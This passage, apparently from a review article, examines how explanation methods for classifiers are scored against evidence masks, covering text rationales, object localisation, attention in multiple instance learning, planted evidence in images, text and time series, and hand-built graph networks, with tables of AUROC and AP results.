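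Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the human annotators and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.84 for SST-2, 0.64 for CoLA and 0.46 for HateXplain. The low agreement on HateXplain makes any ranking of methods on that dataset less reliable.

Mihaila compares ExpNet with twelve established methods and a random baseline. ExpNet's AUROC is above 0.7 on all three datasets, though some gradient-based methods score slightly higher on CoLA and HateXplain. The paper shows the AUROC values only in a chart.

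The CoLA results show why AUROC is a better guide than F1, on which ExpNet scores highest for every dataset. The established methods select the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each sentence, but most CoLA sentences appear to be shorter than that. Many methods therefore selected almost every token, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.22. With an evidence share of 0.216, marking every token would give an F1 of 2 × 0.216 / 1.216, or 0.355. The twelve methods scored between 0.323 and 0.356, so their F1 tells us almost nothing about the quality of their scores. The random baseline beat all of them with 0.387 in a single run, probably partly by luck, because random marking can't average more than 0.355 at this evidence share.

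ExpNet's lead in F1 on CoLA, where it scores 0.468, is thus mostly due to an unsuitable cut-off. ExpNet does not lead on AUROC, which uses no cut-off. Its results are still meaningful, because it was not trained on this task and is competitive with fixed rules that have been refined over many years.

An AUROC of 0.7 should be compared with a better baseline than 0.5, though, because annotators avoid stop words. A rule that ranks all other words above stop words will therefore beat a random ranking without using any model. When Chiang and Lee asked for words that support the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, workers marked 36% of the words on average, and 21% of the marked words were stop words. Assuming stop words made up 40% of the text, the rule would have an AUROC of about 0.65. Evaluators could easily include such a rule in their comparisons.

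A good test result is also harder to interpret when the explainer is learned. ExpNet is trained to reproduce people's marks, so it may give a high score to a word that people find important but BERT didn't use. ExpNet takes BERT's attention weights as input, but that alone doesn't guarantee that its scores reflect how BERT made the prediction.

### Object outlines in photographs

Image researchers can use the outlines of objects as masks. Class activation mapping (CAM) is the standard method for locating objects from image labels alone. Its maps tend to concentrate on the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Most later methods were designed to spread the scores over the whole object, for example by hiding parts of the image during training.

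*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study described in the first section, lists the thresholds used for the published results. The threshold was 0.2 for CAM and 0.15 for CutMix, a later method. One team searched for a good value, another did not discuss the threshold, and the value in the code is unknown for two methods.

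Accuracy on bird photographs rose over the same period, but a result counted as correct only if the classifier also named the bird correctly, so a better classifier could raise accuracy without a better map. Two of the later methods improved classification, by 2.8 and 2.3 percentage points on average, but not localisation. In their original conference paper, Choe and colleagues called the recent progress "illusory". In the extended version, they wrote more cautiously that it may be an overestimate.

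Their threshold-free measure, pixel AP, is AP computed with steps over the pooled pixels of all test images. The extended version computes pixel AP separately for each object class and averages the results, so that classes with large objects do not dominate.

Each method got equal tuning data and 30 random settings to try. The table shows CAM, the best and worst of the five newer methods by average score, and two references. ImageNet has only boxes around its objects, so its column shows the percentage of boxes located correctly at the best threshold.

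| Method | ImageNet (boxes) | Birds (pixel AP) | OpenImages (pixel AP) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix (best newer method) | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| ACoL (worst newer method) | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Network trained on a few outlines or boxes | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Blob in the image centre | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

None of the five newer methods beat CAM on average. The average mixes two kinds of measurement, but none of the five beat CAM on either pixel AP column, and only one did on ImageNet, by 0.2 points. The result changed little when Choe and colleagues divided each map by its maximum instead of using min-max scaling. CutMix then scored 0.2 points higher than CAM on average, and the other four still scored lower.

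### Two references that explain nothing

The last two rows of the table deserve more attention than the differences between methods. The centre blob gives every image the same scores, highest in the middle and falling towards the edges. It uses neither the photograph nor the classifier, yet it reaches 55.9 on birds because photographers usually put the bird in the middle. Many randomly chosen settings of the real methods did worse on this dataset.

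A pixel AP of 55.9 is hard to judge without the chance level. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) reports that on OpenImages, a map that marks every pixel, or none, has a pixel AP of 27.2. All pixels are tied in such a map, so precision equals the share of pixels that are evidence. With 27.2 as chance, CAM's 60.5 becomes a corrected score of 0.46, and the centre blob's 46.7 becomes 0.27. These values are rough because the two papers may average over classes differently, but the centre blob still gets more than half of CAM's advantage over chance just by marking the middle of the image.

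Phang and colleagues also tested a map that marks only the central half of the image. It scored 36.7, ten points lower than the blob. Both maps highlight the centre, but the blob ranks the pixels from the centre outwards, while the other map has only two values. A method that produces nearly black-and-white maps therefore loses points on pixel AP even if it marks a sensible region.

The other reference in the table is a network that Choe and colleagues trained directly to find objects. It learned from the images that the other methods used only for tuning, between 5 and 25 per class, and beat all of them. Choe and colleagues suggest that, for locating objects, a few labelled images may be more useful for training than for tuning. But the network doesn't explain any classifier's decisions. Like ExpNet, it learned from masks what people want to see, so a high score in this table doesn't show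 that a method explains a classifier.

### When the background is real evidence

Choe and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an accurate score map can fail. If each patch of an image is scored by the probability that an image containing such a patch shows a duck, the scores are ideal for a classifier because they measure exactly how informative each patch is. But a threshold can separate the duck from its background only if every part of the duck is at least as informative as every part of the background.

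Pictures of ducks violate this condition because most show water behind the duck, and the feet are often out of sight. If a patch of water raises the probability of "duck" more than a patch showing feet does, water ranks above feet, and no threshold selects the feet without the water. AP and AUROC both count this as an error, although the scores are correct, because the outline marks where the duck is rather than what the evidence for "duck" is.

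The remedy is to add many pictures of water without ducks to the training set. Water then becomes less informative, and ideal scores move closer to the outline. Choe and colleagues suspect that the bird dataset is difficult because every image shows a bird, so a classifier never has to learn what distinguishes a bird from its surroundings.

On OpenImages, two general explanation methods scored below CAM's mean pixel AP of 60.5. Plain gradients got 54.8, and integrated gradients, which average the gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, got 57.5. A variant that averages modified gradients over noisy copies of the image got 44.9, less than the centre blob. All of these maps were first blurred heavily, because raw gradients are grainy and blurring improved their scores. Blurring helps the maps fill an outline, but there is no reason to think it makes them describe the classifier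 better. The results are a sound comparison of how well the methods find objects, but much less certain evidence of how well they explain the classifier's predictions.

Pixel AP can also rank methods differently from measures based on boxes. Phang and colleagues trained networks to produce maps by hiding or keeping parts of the image and observing how the classifier's output changed. In their first round of six designs, the one with the highest pixel AP, 64.2, placed its boxes wrongly in 41.2% of cases. The design with the fewest box errors, 34.0%, had a pixel AP of 55.2. Several things could explain the reversal, since the two measures used different photographs and the boxes depended on a cut-off at each map's average value. Phang and colleagues selected designs by box error, the more common measure at the time, so they dropped the design with the highest pixel AP.

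Researchers have since used pixel AP on medical images, for example in the mammography study by Liu and colleagues. Some still use fixed cut-offs, as Aksoy did for skin lesions in 2025.

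## Tests on bags whose key items are known

People who mark the evidence in a text or photograph can leave out cues that justify the label. Multiple instance learning largely avoids this problem, because the key items determine the bag's label by definition. In the standard version, every item has a label of 0 or 1, and a bag is positive if it contains at least one item labelled 1. Training uses only the bag labels. The evaluator then uses the item labels as the evidence mask, usually for positive bags only.

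### Attention pooling

Most models in these tests combine the items of a bag by attention pooling, in the form that *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* proposed. It has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each item *i* into a vector *hᵢ*, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. A smaller network turns each vector into one raw value, *uᵢ* = *w* · tanh(*V* *hᵢ*). The matrix *V* and the vector *w* hold numbers learned in training, and tanh squeezes its inputs into the range from −1 to 1.
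3. The softmax function turns the raw values into weights *a*₁ to *a_N* that sum to 1.
4. The model adds up the weighted vectors, *z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + ... + *a_N* *h_N*, and a classifier predicts the bag's label from *z*.

GABMIL, the gated model from the five-item example, also multiplies each tanh value by a learned factor between 0 and 1.

The weights also serve as importance scores. The 2018 paper says that key instances should "ideally" receive high weights in a positive bag. This is not guaranteed, because training rewards only correct bag labels. If all the weights are equal, *z* is the plain average of the items, which can be enough to tell positive bags from negative ones.

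### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Haab and colleagues measured how often attention fails in this way. They built bags of 250 items from three kinds of data: vectors of four random numbers, handwritten digits, and protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. Each kind of data had up to two special groups of items, such as 3s and 9s among the digits, and one of three rules set the label:

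- Any: the bag is positive if it contains an item from the first group.
- AND: the bag is positive if it contains items from both groups.
- XOR: the bag is positive if it contains items from exactly one of the groups.

Key items have no standard definition under AND and XOR, so Haab and colleagues counted both groups as evidence. For each task, they chose the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy and trained each one 100 times from different random starting points. They called an explanation bad if its AUROC was below 0.65.

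The spread in the table is the largest gap that any configuration had between the best and worst AUROC among the most accurate tenth of its runs. The last column shows the result of averaging the attention weights of 20 models with mixed configurations.

| Data | Rule | Mean AUROC | Largest spread | Bad single models | Bad averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Any | 0.75 | 0.74 | 5.3% | 0.0% |
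| Random numbers | AND | 0.59 | 0.69 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Random numbers | XOR | 0.72 | 0.28 | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| Digits | Any | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Cells | Any | 0.76 | 0.62 | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 0.81 | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 0.63 | 10.7% | 0.0% |

Some of the means are better than they look. For random numbers under the "any" rule, key and irrelevant items overlap so much that the best possible score for single items would have an AUROC of only about 0.92.

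The spreads are more worrying, because a spread of 0.83 means that the worst of those accurate runs had an AUROC of at most 0.17. Random rankings of 250 items rarely have an AUROC far from 0.5, so that model consistently gave more attention to irrelevant items than to key ones.

Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the attention. For random numbers under the "any" rule, every run of the five configurations reached 100% validation accuracy, regardless of its attention. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.50 for random numbers under AND and 0.65 under XOR, but between −0.03 and 0.12 for the other tasks.

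The design of the bags probably explains part of this. Under the "any" rule, about half of the items in a positive bag are key. With random numbers, each of the four coordinates averages about 0.5 over a positive bag and 0 over a negative one, and these averages vary by only about 0.07 from bag to bag. A model that weights all items equally can therefore separate such bags almost perfectly. Haab and colleagues found that their bad models spread attention nearly evenly over most of the data. They report similar results for other proportions, except when a group was extremely rare or the bags were very small.

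Averaging 20 models removed the bad explanations in seven of the nine tasks. It worked less well for random numbers under AND, where the share of bad explanations fell from 69.3% to 32.0% with 20 runs of one configuration and to 15.3% with mixed configurations. Haab and colleagues suspect that the models disagreed too much about the items, and suggest majority voting instead. Averaging is also a problem for anyone who wants to explain one particular model, because it hides the fault if that model attends to the wrong items.

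### A baseline that never looks at the scan

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea on real data, using 21,744 CT scans of the head. Each scan is a bag of 20 to 60 slices, and its label indicates whether there is bleeding anywhere in the skull. Radiologists had also labelled every slice, but the study used those labels only for grading.

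The comparison included plain attention pooling and two extensions. TransMIL lets the slices exchange information before pooling, and SmAP smooths the features of neighbouring slices. The comparison also included a baseline that ignores the image and gives every scan the same bell-shaped weights, highest at the middle slice.

| Weights | Slice AUROC | Slice AUPRC | Scan AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.920 |
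| Attention pooling | 0.736 | 0.634 | 0.919 |
| TransMIL | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.925 |
| SmAP | 0.831 | 0.713 | 0.925 |
| Bell curve | 0.850 | 0.710 | – |

The bell curve has the best slice AUROC and ties with SmAP on AUPRC. Slices with bleeding tend to lie near the middle of a scan, so position alone helps a lot in locating them. If attention pooling were compared only with the chance level of 0.5, it would seem to have found the bleeding, but the bell curve does better without using the image.

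The last column shows that equal weights classify scans as well as learned attention does, even though they contain no information about which slices matter. This supports the argument about averages.

The follow-up *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) shows more clearly that a model's attention can get much better at ranking slices while its scan predictions hardly improve. It adds a training penalty that pulls the attention towards a bell curve. The curve takes its centre and width from the attention itself, so it can sit anywhere in the scan. On chest scans with blood clots in the lungs, the penalty raised the slice AUROC of attention pooling from 0.558, which is near chance, to 0.866, almost level with the 0.871 of a classifier trained on the slice labels. Scan AUROC rose only from 0.664 to 0.678, which is within the variation between data splits.

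### Handwriting, signatures and fact checking

Xu and colleagues ran three tasks in which the model compares a query with a bag. In the handwriting task, from the five-item example, the model looks for digits by the query's writer. In the signature task, the bag holds two to eight genuine signatures, and the query may be genuine, unrelated to all of them or a professional forgery. In the fact-checking task, the query is a claim and the bag holds up to 47 passages from Wikipedia, which may or may not support it.

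The table shows AUROC for the bag labels and for the key instances, averaged over three rounds with newly sampled training data.

| Model | Handwriting: label | Handwriting: key | Signatures: label | Signatures: key | Facts: label | Facts: key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.864 | 0.584 |
| GABMIL | 0.660 | 0.506 | 0.688 | 0.533 | 0.864 | 0.644 |
| PMA | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.756 | 0.558 | 0.855 | 0.620 |
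| CAP-VEMA | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.995 | 0.886 | 0.835 |
| CAP-DBA | 0.731 | 0.825 | 0.814 | 0.993 | 0.898 | 0.851 |

On signatures, PMA classified better than the baseline but found the key instances much less often. The evidence for the second difference is stronger, because the gap in key-instance AUROC is more than seven times its standard error, while the gap in label AUROC is about twice its standard error and comes from only three rounds. In one bag, PMA gave its lowest weight to the only matching signature and still predicted correctly with high confidence.

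The two CAP models showed the opposite pattern. They ranked the matching signatures almost perfectly but predicted only about 67% of the labels correctly. Finding the matching signature is the easy step. The model then has to decide whether the query is genuine or forged, which the key-instance score does not measure.

GABMIL and PMA were close to random on handwriting because they compute the bag's attention weights without using the query, and more training would not change that. If the query changes to a digit by another writer, the key items change, but the ranking stays the same. The CAP models compare every item with the query when they compute attention. GABMIL and PMA can still classify somewhat better than chance, probably because the weighted average includes some information from every item, including the key ones.

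The five models rank in the same order by AP as by key-instance AUROC on all three tasks. GABMIL and PMA ranked the handwriting almost at random, so their APs of 0.479 and 0.487 roughly estimate the chance level. With this estimate, CAP-VEMA's AP of 0.784 corresponds to a chance-corrected score of about 0.58. On signatures, the CAP models had an AP of 0.99, compared with 0.68 for the baseline and 0.52 for PMA. On fact checking, AP ranged from 0.384 for the baseline to 0.743 for CAP-DBA.

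The baseline deserves more credit than these numbers give it. All but one of its scores tie at zero, so if it picks a key instance in a bag with *m* of them, its AUROC is:

(1 + 1/*m*) / 2

If an explanation marks only one item and that item is key, its AUROC is 1 in a bag with one key item, 0.75 with two and 0.67 with three. The baseline could therefore score below 0.75 even if it always chose a key item. It computes a similarity between the query and every item but keeps only the highest, so scoring all the similarities would have been fairer.

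The same ties make it harder to tell why the CAP models do better. When Xu and colleagues replaced the baseline's attention with CAP-VEMA's new attention function, key-instance AUROC rose by 0.135 on handwriting and 0.228 on signatures. Some of that gain may come just from ranking all the items instead of one. Label AUROC also rose, by 0.025 and 0.047, which ties among the items' scores cannot explain.

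### What larger bags change

In another handwriting experiment, Xu and colleagues used bags averaging 10, 20 and 50 items and reported that all models got worse as the bags grew. They attributed this to a falling share of key items. The source data contain few images of the same digit by the same writer, so larger bags mostly gain irrelevant items.

A falling share also lowers the chance level of AP, which the earlier formula gives approximately.

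| Average items per bag | Share of key instances | Chance AP | Chance AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.066 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

Whether this matters depends on the test bags. Xu and colleagues say they changed the training data, and their counts of key instances refer to training bags, but they don't say whether the test bags also grew. If the test bags stayed the same, so did chance AP, and a lower AP means that the models learned less. If the test bags also grew, the AP of a random ranking would have dropped from 0.44 to 0.13, and a fall in AP by itself would show very little.

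AUROC is the better guide here because its chance level stays the same. Xu and colleagues plot it alongside AP, but they don't separate the two when they state that all models deteriorated. That statement can hardly apply to the AUROC of GABMIL and PMA, which was already near 0.51 on handwriting in the main experiment and had almost no room to fall. If the AUROC of these two models stayed near 0.5 while their AP dropped sharply, the test bags must have contained a smaller share of key instances.

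Some independent evidence suggests that scarce key instances are harder to find. In *Oral cancer detection and interpretation*, Koriakina, Sladoje and colleagues (2022) built bags of thousands of digits, coloured and blurred to resemble cells, with 4s as the key instances. Item-level AUROC was lower on average when 5% of the items were 4s than when 10% or 20% were, and AUROC's chance level can't explain the difference because it is 0.5 whatever the share of 4s.

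However, their scoring rule can explain part of it. A key instance counted as found only if the model predicted that its bag was positive, so every misclassified positive bag lowered the item score. In one round with 5% key instances, one version of attention pooling classified all the positive test bags as negative. The rule also helps to explain why accuracy and item-level AUROC rose together in this study, whereas Haab and colleagues found little connection between them.

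### Evidence for and against a class

In all of these tests, each item is either evidence or not, but an item can also count against a class. Chraki and colleagues label an item 1 if it supports a given class, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it does neither. They compute one AUPRC for how well high attention identifies the items labelled 1 and another, with the ranking reversed, for how well low attention identifies the items labelled −1. They report the first AUPRC and the average of the two.

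The tests use two sets of digit bags. In Four Bags, only 8s and 9s determine a bag's class. Bags with 8s but no 9s form class 1, bags with 9s but no 8s form class 2, bags with both digits form class 3, and all other bags form class 0. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and counts against classes 0 and 2. In Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 is evidence only if the same bag contains a 3.

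Their own model, CAR-MIL, computes two sets of attention values and shares the rest of the network between them. Training pushes the two resulting predictions apart but keeps the attention values close to each other. The second set serves as the score for evidence against a class. The table gives AUPRC in percent.

| Scores | Adjacent Pairs: for | Adjacent Pairs: against | Four Bags: for | Four Bags: against |
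|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Attention pooling | 76.9 | 46.1 | 86.8 | 19.4 |
| TransMIL | 81.5 | 41.9 | 81.6 | 22.2 |
| Attention pooling, one item at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 92.6 |

Reversed attention is worse than random at finding evidence against a class, which may be because of the labelling rules. A bag never contains evidence against its own class, so any item that counts against another class, such as an 8 in a class 1 bag, also supports the right one. A good model gives that item a lot of attention, so the reversed ranking puts it last. This failure is not visible in attention pooling's published average on Adjacent Pairs, which combines a clear success with a result below chance. The average is 61.5, slightly above the random 54.2.

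The fourth row comes from the same kind of model as the second, but Chraki and colleagues fed it one item at a time and recorded the predictions instead of reading its attention weights. This gives each item a separate score for each class. Almost all of CAR-MIL's advantage on Four Bags disappears in this comparison. The standard model had learned what each digit meant for each class, but a single list of attention weights could not show this. On Adjacent Pairs, CAR-MIL keeps a lead of five to seven points, although its results varied by about as much between runs.

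### Tumour slides and cell samples

Only the first half of this test is possible on real slides, because pathologists mark tumour but not the tissue that is evidence against it. Chraki and colleagues used CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node slides for detecting breast cancer that has spread.

| Model | Slide AUROC | Tumour patch AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 99.9 | 28.2 |
| DSMIL | 98.9 | 80.6 |
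| Attention pooling | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| CAR-MIL, first version | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| CAR-MIL, second version | 99.3 | 91.7 |
| ACMIL | 99.4 | 95.4 |

The two versions of CAR-MIL use different measures of the distance between attention values. One scores slightly above plain attention pooling and the other slightly below, so the results give little evidence that the method helps locate tumours.

TransMIL is the most extreme case of accurate classification with the wrong key instances. With an AUPRC of 28.2, its attention weights are a poor guide to the tumour, but the model may still have used the tumour in its classification. Its patches exchange information before pooling, so the weight of a patch need not reflect what that patch shows. TransMIL also approximates its attention to save computation, and Chraki and colleagues call the resulting maps approximate proxies. Xu and colleagues left a similar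 model out of their key-instance scores because researchers disagree about how to extract its attention.

Good results on one collection don't carry over to another either. *SGPMIL* (2025) reports a patch-level AUROC of 0.910 for attention pooling on CAMELYON16, but only 0.560 on BRACS, a set of breast biopsies. The annotations in BRACS are sparse, so some patches counted as errors may show real lesions. The BRACS task is also much harder. In experiments by Chraki and colleagues, attention pooling had a balanced accuracy of only 38% over the seven tissue classes in BRACS.

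Most medical data has no mask, and the best available check is to have an expert examine the highest-ranked items. Koriakina and colleagues did this with mouth cells from 24 people, half of whom had oral cancer. They compared attention pooling with a simpler method that gives every cell its patient's label and trains on single cells. On average, attention pooling classified more than 75% of patients correctly, and the simpler method more than 90%. A specialist examined 117 sets of the 36 highest-scoring cells from patients whom the models had classified as positive, and found no suspicious cells in 93 of the sets.

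Many of the cells were normal ones from the surface of the mouth. Koriakina and colleagues think the models may have selected them because they happened to be more common in the samples from cancer patients. If so, these cells helped predict the label in this small dataset, even though they are not a sign of cancer.

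## Tests with planted evidence and with models built by hand

An explanation may score badly against an evidence mask because the explanation method failed to show what the model used, or because the model used something outside the mask and the method showed this correctly. The score alone doesn't show which happened. This ambiguity applied to the normal mouth cells in the oral cancer study and to the weak results on FEVER.

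*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns to detect cancer in X-rays. Some of the images come from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner. Most of the centre's patients have cancer, so the network can do well by detecting the timestamp. An explanation that highlights the timestamp is correct, but it scores as badly as an incorrect one when compared with a mask of the tumours.

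Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by controlling the data so that an accurate model can rely on only one piece of evidence. They can remove most of the remaining ambiguity by building the model by hand.

### Forcing a model to use the planted evidence

Printing a watermark on every positive image doesn't ensure that the model relies on it, because the model could still use the tumour. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the label. A model trained on it did well with the animal alone, the background alone or both, so nobody could tell which of them a correct explanation should highlight.

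Their own procedure therefore weakens the original evidence as well:

1. Keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. Without the planted evidence, no model can now expect an accuracy above *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger.
2. Change the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to the positive ones.
3. Train a model. If its accuracy is clearly above that limit, it must be using the change.
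4. Measure how much of the explanation falls on the part of the image where the change can occur.

With *r* = 0.5, the labels are random with even odds, and only the watermark predicts them. A model that doesn't use the watermark has practically no chance of classifying 95% of 200 test images correctly.

The mask has to cover the watermark's position even on images without one, because a model can correctly predict "negative" from the watermark's absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier tests often left out this area on such images, which risked rejecting correct explanations.

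Researchers tested five explanation methods on photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They planted changes in the photographs by altering blur, brightness or hue, or by adding pixel noise or a watermark. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, and for these networks the methods should have assigned almost all of the importance to the changed region. SHAP came closest, assigning 69% on average to regions that covered 40% of the image. No method was consistently near 100%, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

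In a simpler experiment on text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the model could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

These percentages are shares of the total score, so they can't be converted directly into AUROC. For example, a review might have 100 words, 8 of them articles.

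| Scores | Share on articles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One article gets everything, all other words get zero | 100% | 0.56 |
| Every article gets 10% more than every other word | 8.7% | 1.00 |

The first row could be a faithful explanation, since a model needs only one article to predict the label. It gets the maximum share but a lower AUROC, because it ignores seven redundant articles. The second row has almost the same share as the real attention weights, but a perfect ranking. The real weights probably don't rank the articles perfectly, because in the plotted examples articles stood out only from their immediate neighbours, if at all.

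In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review matched the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, all the same randomly chosen word. Over 11 training runs with the decoys in the first half, the informative articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the decoys received about as much. Models that select a few words and then classify from those words alone did better. They picked out the articles almost perfectly in the simple test, although one of the two variants often chose decoys in the harder test.

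The procedure leaves a little of the ambiguity. The model's accuracy limits how often other features can change its decision, but they could still move its confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 without changing the decision. An explanation of the confidence may then correctly give the background some importance. This is unlikely to account for results as weak as those for attention, but it makes 100% too strict a target. *A Backdoor-Based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors for the same purpose. Backdoors are hidden triggers that a model has learned to respond to.

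### Time series with a known window

Baer wrote a software package, *xaitimesynth*, that plants evidence in time series, because researchers had been writing a new generator for each study. Each series is the sum of a background and a feature. The background can be random noise, a random walk, a trend or a seasonal wave. The feature, such as a peak or a trough, differs between classes and is zero outside a limited window. The package records this window as the evidence mask, then scores explanations against it with AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve and several other metrics.

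In Baer's example, each series has 100 time steps of noise. Series in one class also contain a smooth pulse at a random position, and those in the other contain a fast oscillation, each in a window of 30 steps. The evidence share is 0.3, and the chance level of AP is 0.33.

Even here the mask only approximates what a good model uses. The pulse fades towards the edges of its window, so the outer steps contain little evidence, although the mask counts them fully. The oscillation goes through three complete cycles, but a model may need only one.

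Baer also warns that the generator can create a shortcut by accident, for example if the classes differ in their overall statistics. This could easily happen in the example, because it standardises the data. Suppose the software standardises each finished series separately, and the pulse adds 1 on average inside its window. The pulse then raises the mean of the whole series by 0.3, so subtracting the mean lowers the other 70 steps by 0.3. The oscillation averages zero, so it causes no such shift. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average of those 70 steps would otherwise vary by only about 0.07 from series to series. A model could therefore identify the class almost perfectly from the background alone.

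An evaluator can check for this by blanking out the window and training a second model on the rest. If that model beats chance, the mask is incomplete.

### Graphs in which the planted mask misleads

The problem has received the most attention for graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. Each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbours, and the network then makes a prediction for a node or for the whole graph. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes the pitfalls of scoring explanations of these networks against planted evidence. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) groups these pitfalls under redundant evidence, weak models and trivial explanations.

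The popular test dataset BA-2Motifs illustrates the first two. Each graph contains either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes, and the mask marks all five nodes of whichever shape is present. But a model doesn't have to recognise the whole house. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that, on a dataset with houses, the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases.

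A model doesn't have to recognise both the house and the ring. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a network that converts into readable decision trees. They found that it detected houses and treated a ring as "not a house". In *L2XGNN* (2022), a network with an accuracy of 0.67 relied mostly on the ring, while a different architecture reached 1.0.

The table shows what a perfectly faithful explanation would score on a graph of 25 nodes that contains a house. The explanation ranks in random order the nodes that the model doesn't use.

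| What the model uses | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| The whole house | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the triangle | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Nothing in the house, because it looks for rings | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The explanation method is equally good in every row, but an evaluator who didn't know the model's rule would call it perfect in the first row and useless in the last.

Requiring high accuracy excludes weak models but not models that rely on shortcuts. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examines a network that was 99.64% accurate at classifying graphs by the shape they contain, such as four nodes all joined to one another. The network also predicted the four-node class for six incorrect shapes. These evidently came up too rarely in the test data to lower its accuracy.

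Trivial explanations cause the opposite error. If the evidence always lies close to the node that the network classifies, ranking nodes by their distance from that node will score well without using the network, as the blob in the image centre scored well on photographs. Agarwal and colleagues note that even random nodes or edges can recover the mask in some older datasets.

Their own generator, ShapeGGen, aims to avoid these faults. For data with several valid explanations, they compare an explanation with the mask for each one and keep the best result. In one dataset of molecules, a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups attached can justify the label. Keeping the best result is fairer to the explanation method, but it also raises the average score of random rankings. If either of two elements out of ten is a correct explanation by itself, a random ranking has an average AUROC of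 0.70 against the better of the two masks, instead of 0.5. Evaluators who use this rule should apply it to random scores as well.

### Features that help without predicting the label

Some features help a model even though they are unrelated to the label. Statisticians call them suppressor variables because they let a model remove unwanted variation from another feature.

For example, a model predicts whether the contents of a crate weigh more than 5 kilograms. Its inputs are the weight of the full crate, the weight of the empty crate and the crate's colour. The weight of the empty crate is unrelated to the weight of the contents, because the warehouse assigns crates at random. But the best model has to subtract it from the weight of the full crate.

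The gradients of this difference are 1 for the full crate, −1 for the empty crate and 0 for the colour. A mask that marks the features related to the label is 1, 0, 0. If the evaluator ranks features by absolute score, the two crates tie, and the explanation has an AUROC of 0.75 and an AP of 0.5. If the mask instead marks the features that the model depends on, it is 1, 1, 0, and the same explanation scores 1 on both metrics.

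Either mask can be right, depending on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how the model works needs to see the empty crate in the explanation, but such a feature could badly mislead someone looking for causes or symptoms of a disease, because a high score would suggest a link with the disease that doesn't exist. Researchers who use planted evidence should state which of these purposes their mask serves.

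Planted data can contain suppressors unintentionally. If a series has a random walk as its background, the step just before the window shows the level from which the feature starts. A good model can subtract that level to detect the feature more reliably, and a faithful explanation would then highlight a step outside the mask. Independent noise avoids this because the steps outside the window carry no information about the noise inside it.

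### Networks with weights set by hand

With planted evidence, researchers always have to infer what the model learned. In *WOMBAT*, Dominik Matuszek and colleagues avoid this by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule.

The simplest networks are easy to follow. One detects the formyl group, which is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. It works in three steps:

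1. Each atom starts with a code for its element and its number of hydrogens.
2. Each atom receives a message along every bond. A message is the product of three checks, on the sender, the receiver and the type of bond, so it is zero if any check fails. One set of weights responds to a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and another to a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to anything.
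3. A final step, the readout, checks whether both responses occur at the same atom.

Larger motifs need up to seven rounds of messages. Adding a negative constant to the sum of the messages lets a network count neighbours. The motifs come from a published list of 4,860 chemical patterns, but only from the one-third without rings, because standard networks of this type can't reliably detect rings.

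Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on more than five million molecules without its motif, including many that shared at least half of the motif's chemical features. They found no errors. The number of molecules with the motif ranged from 24 for the largest motif to five million for some small ones.

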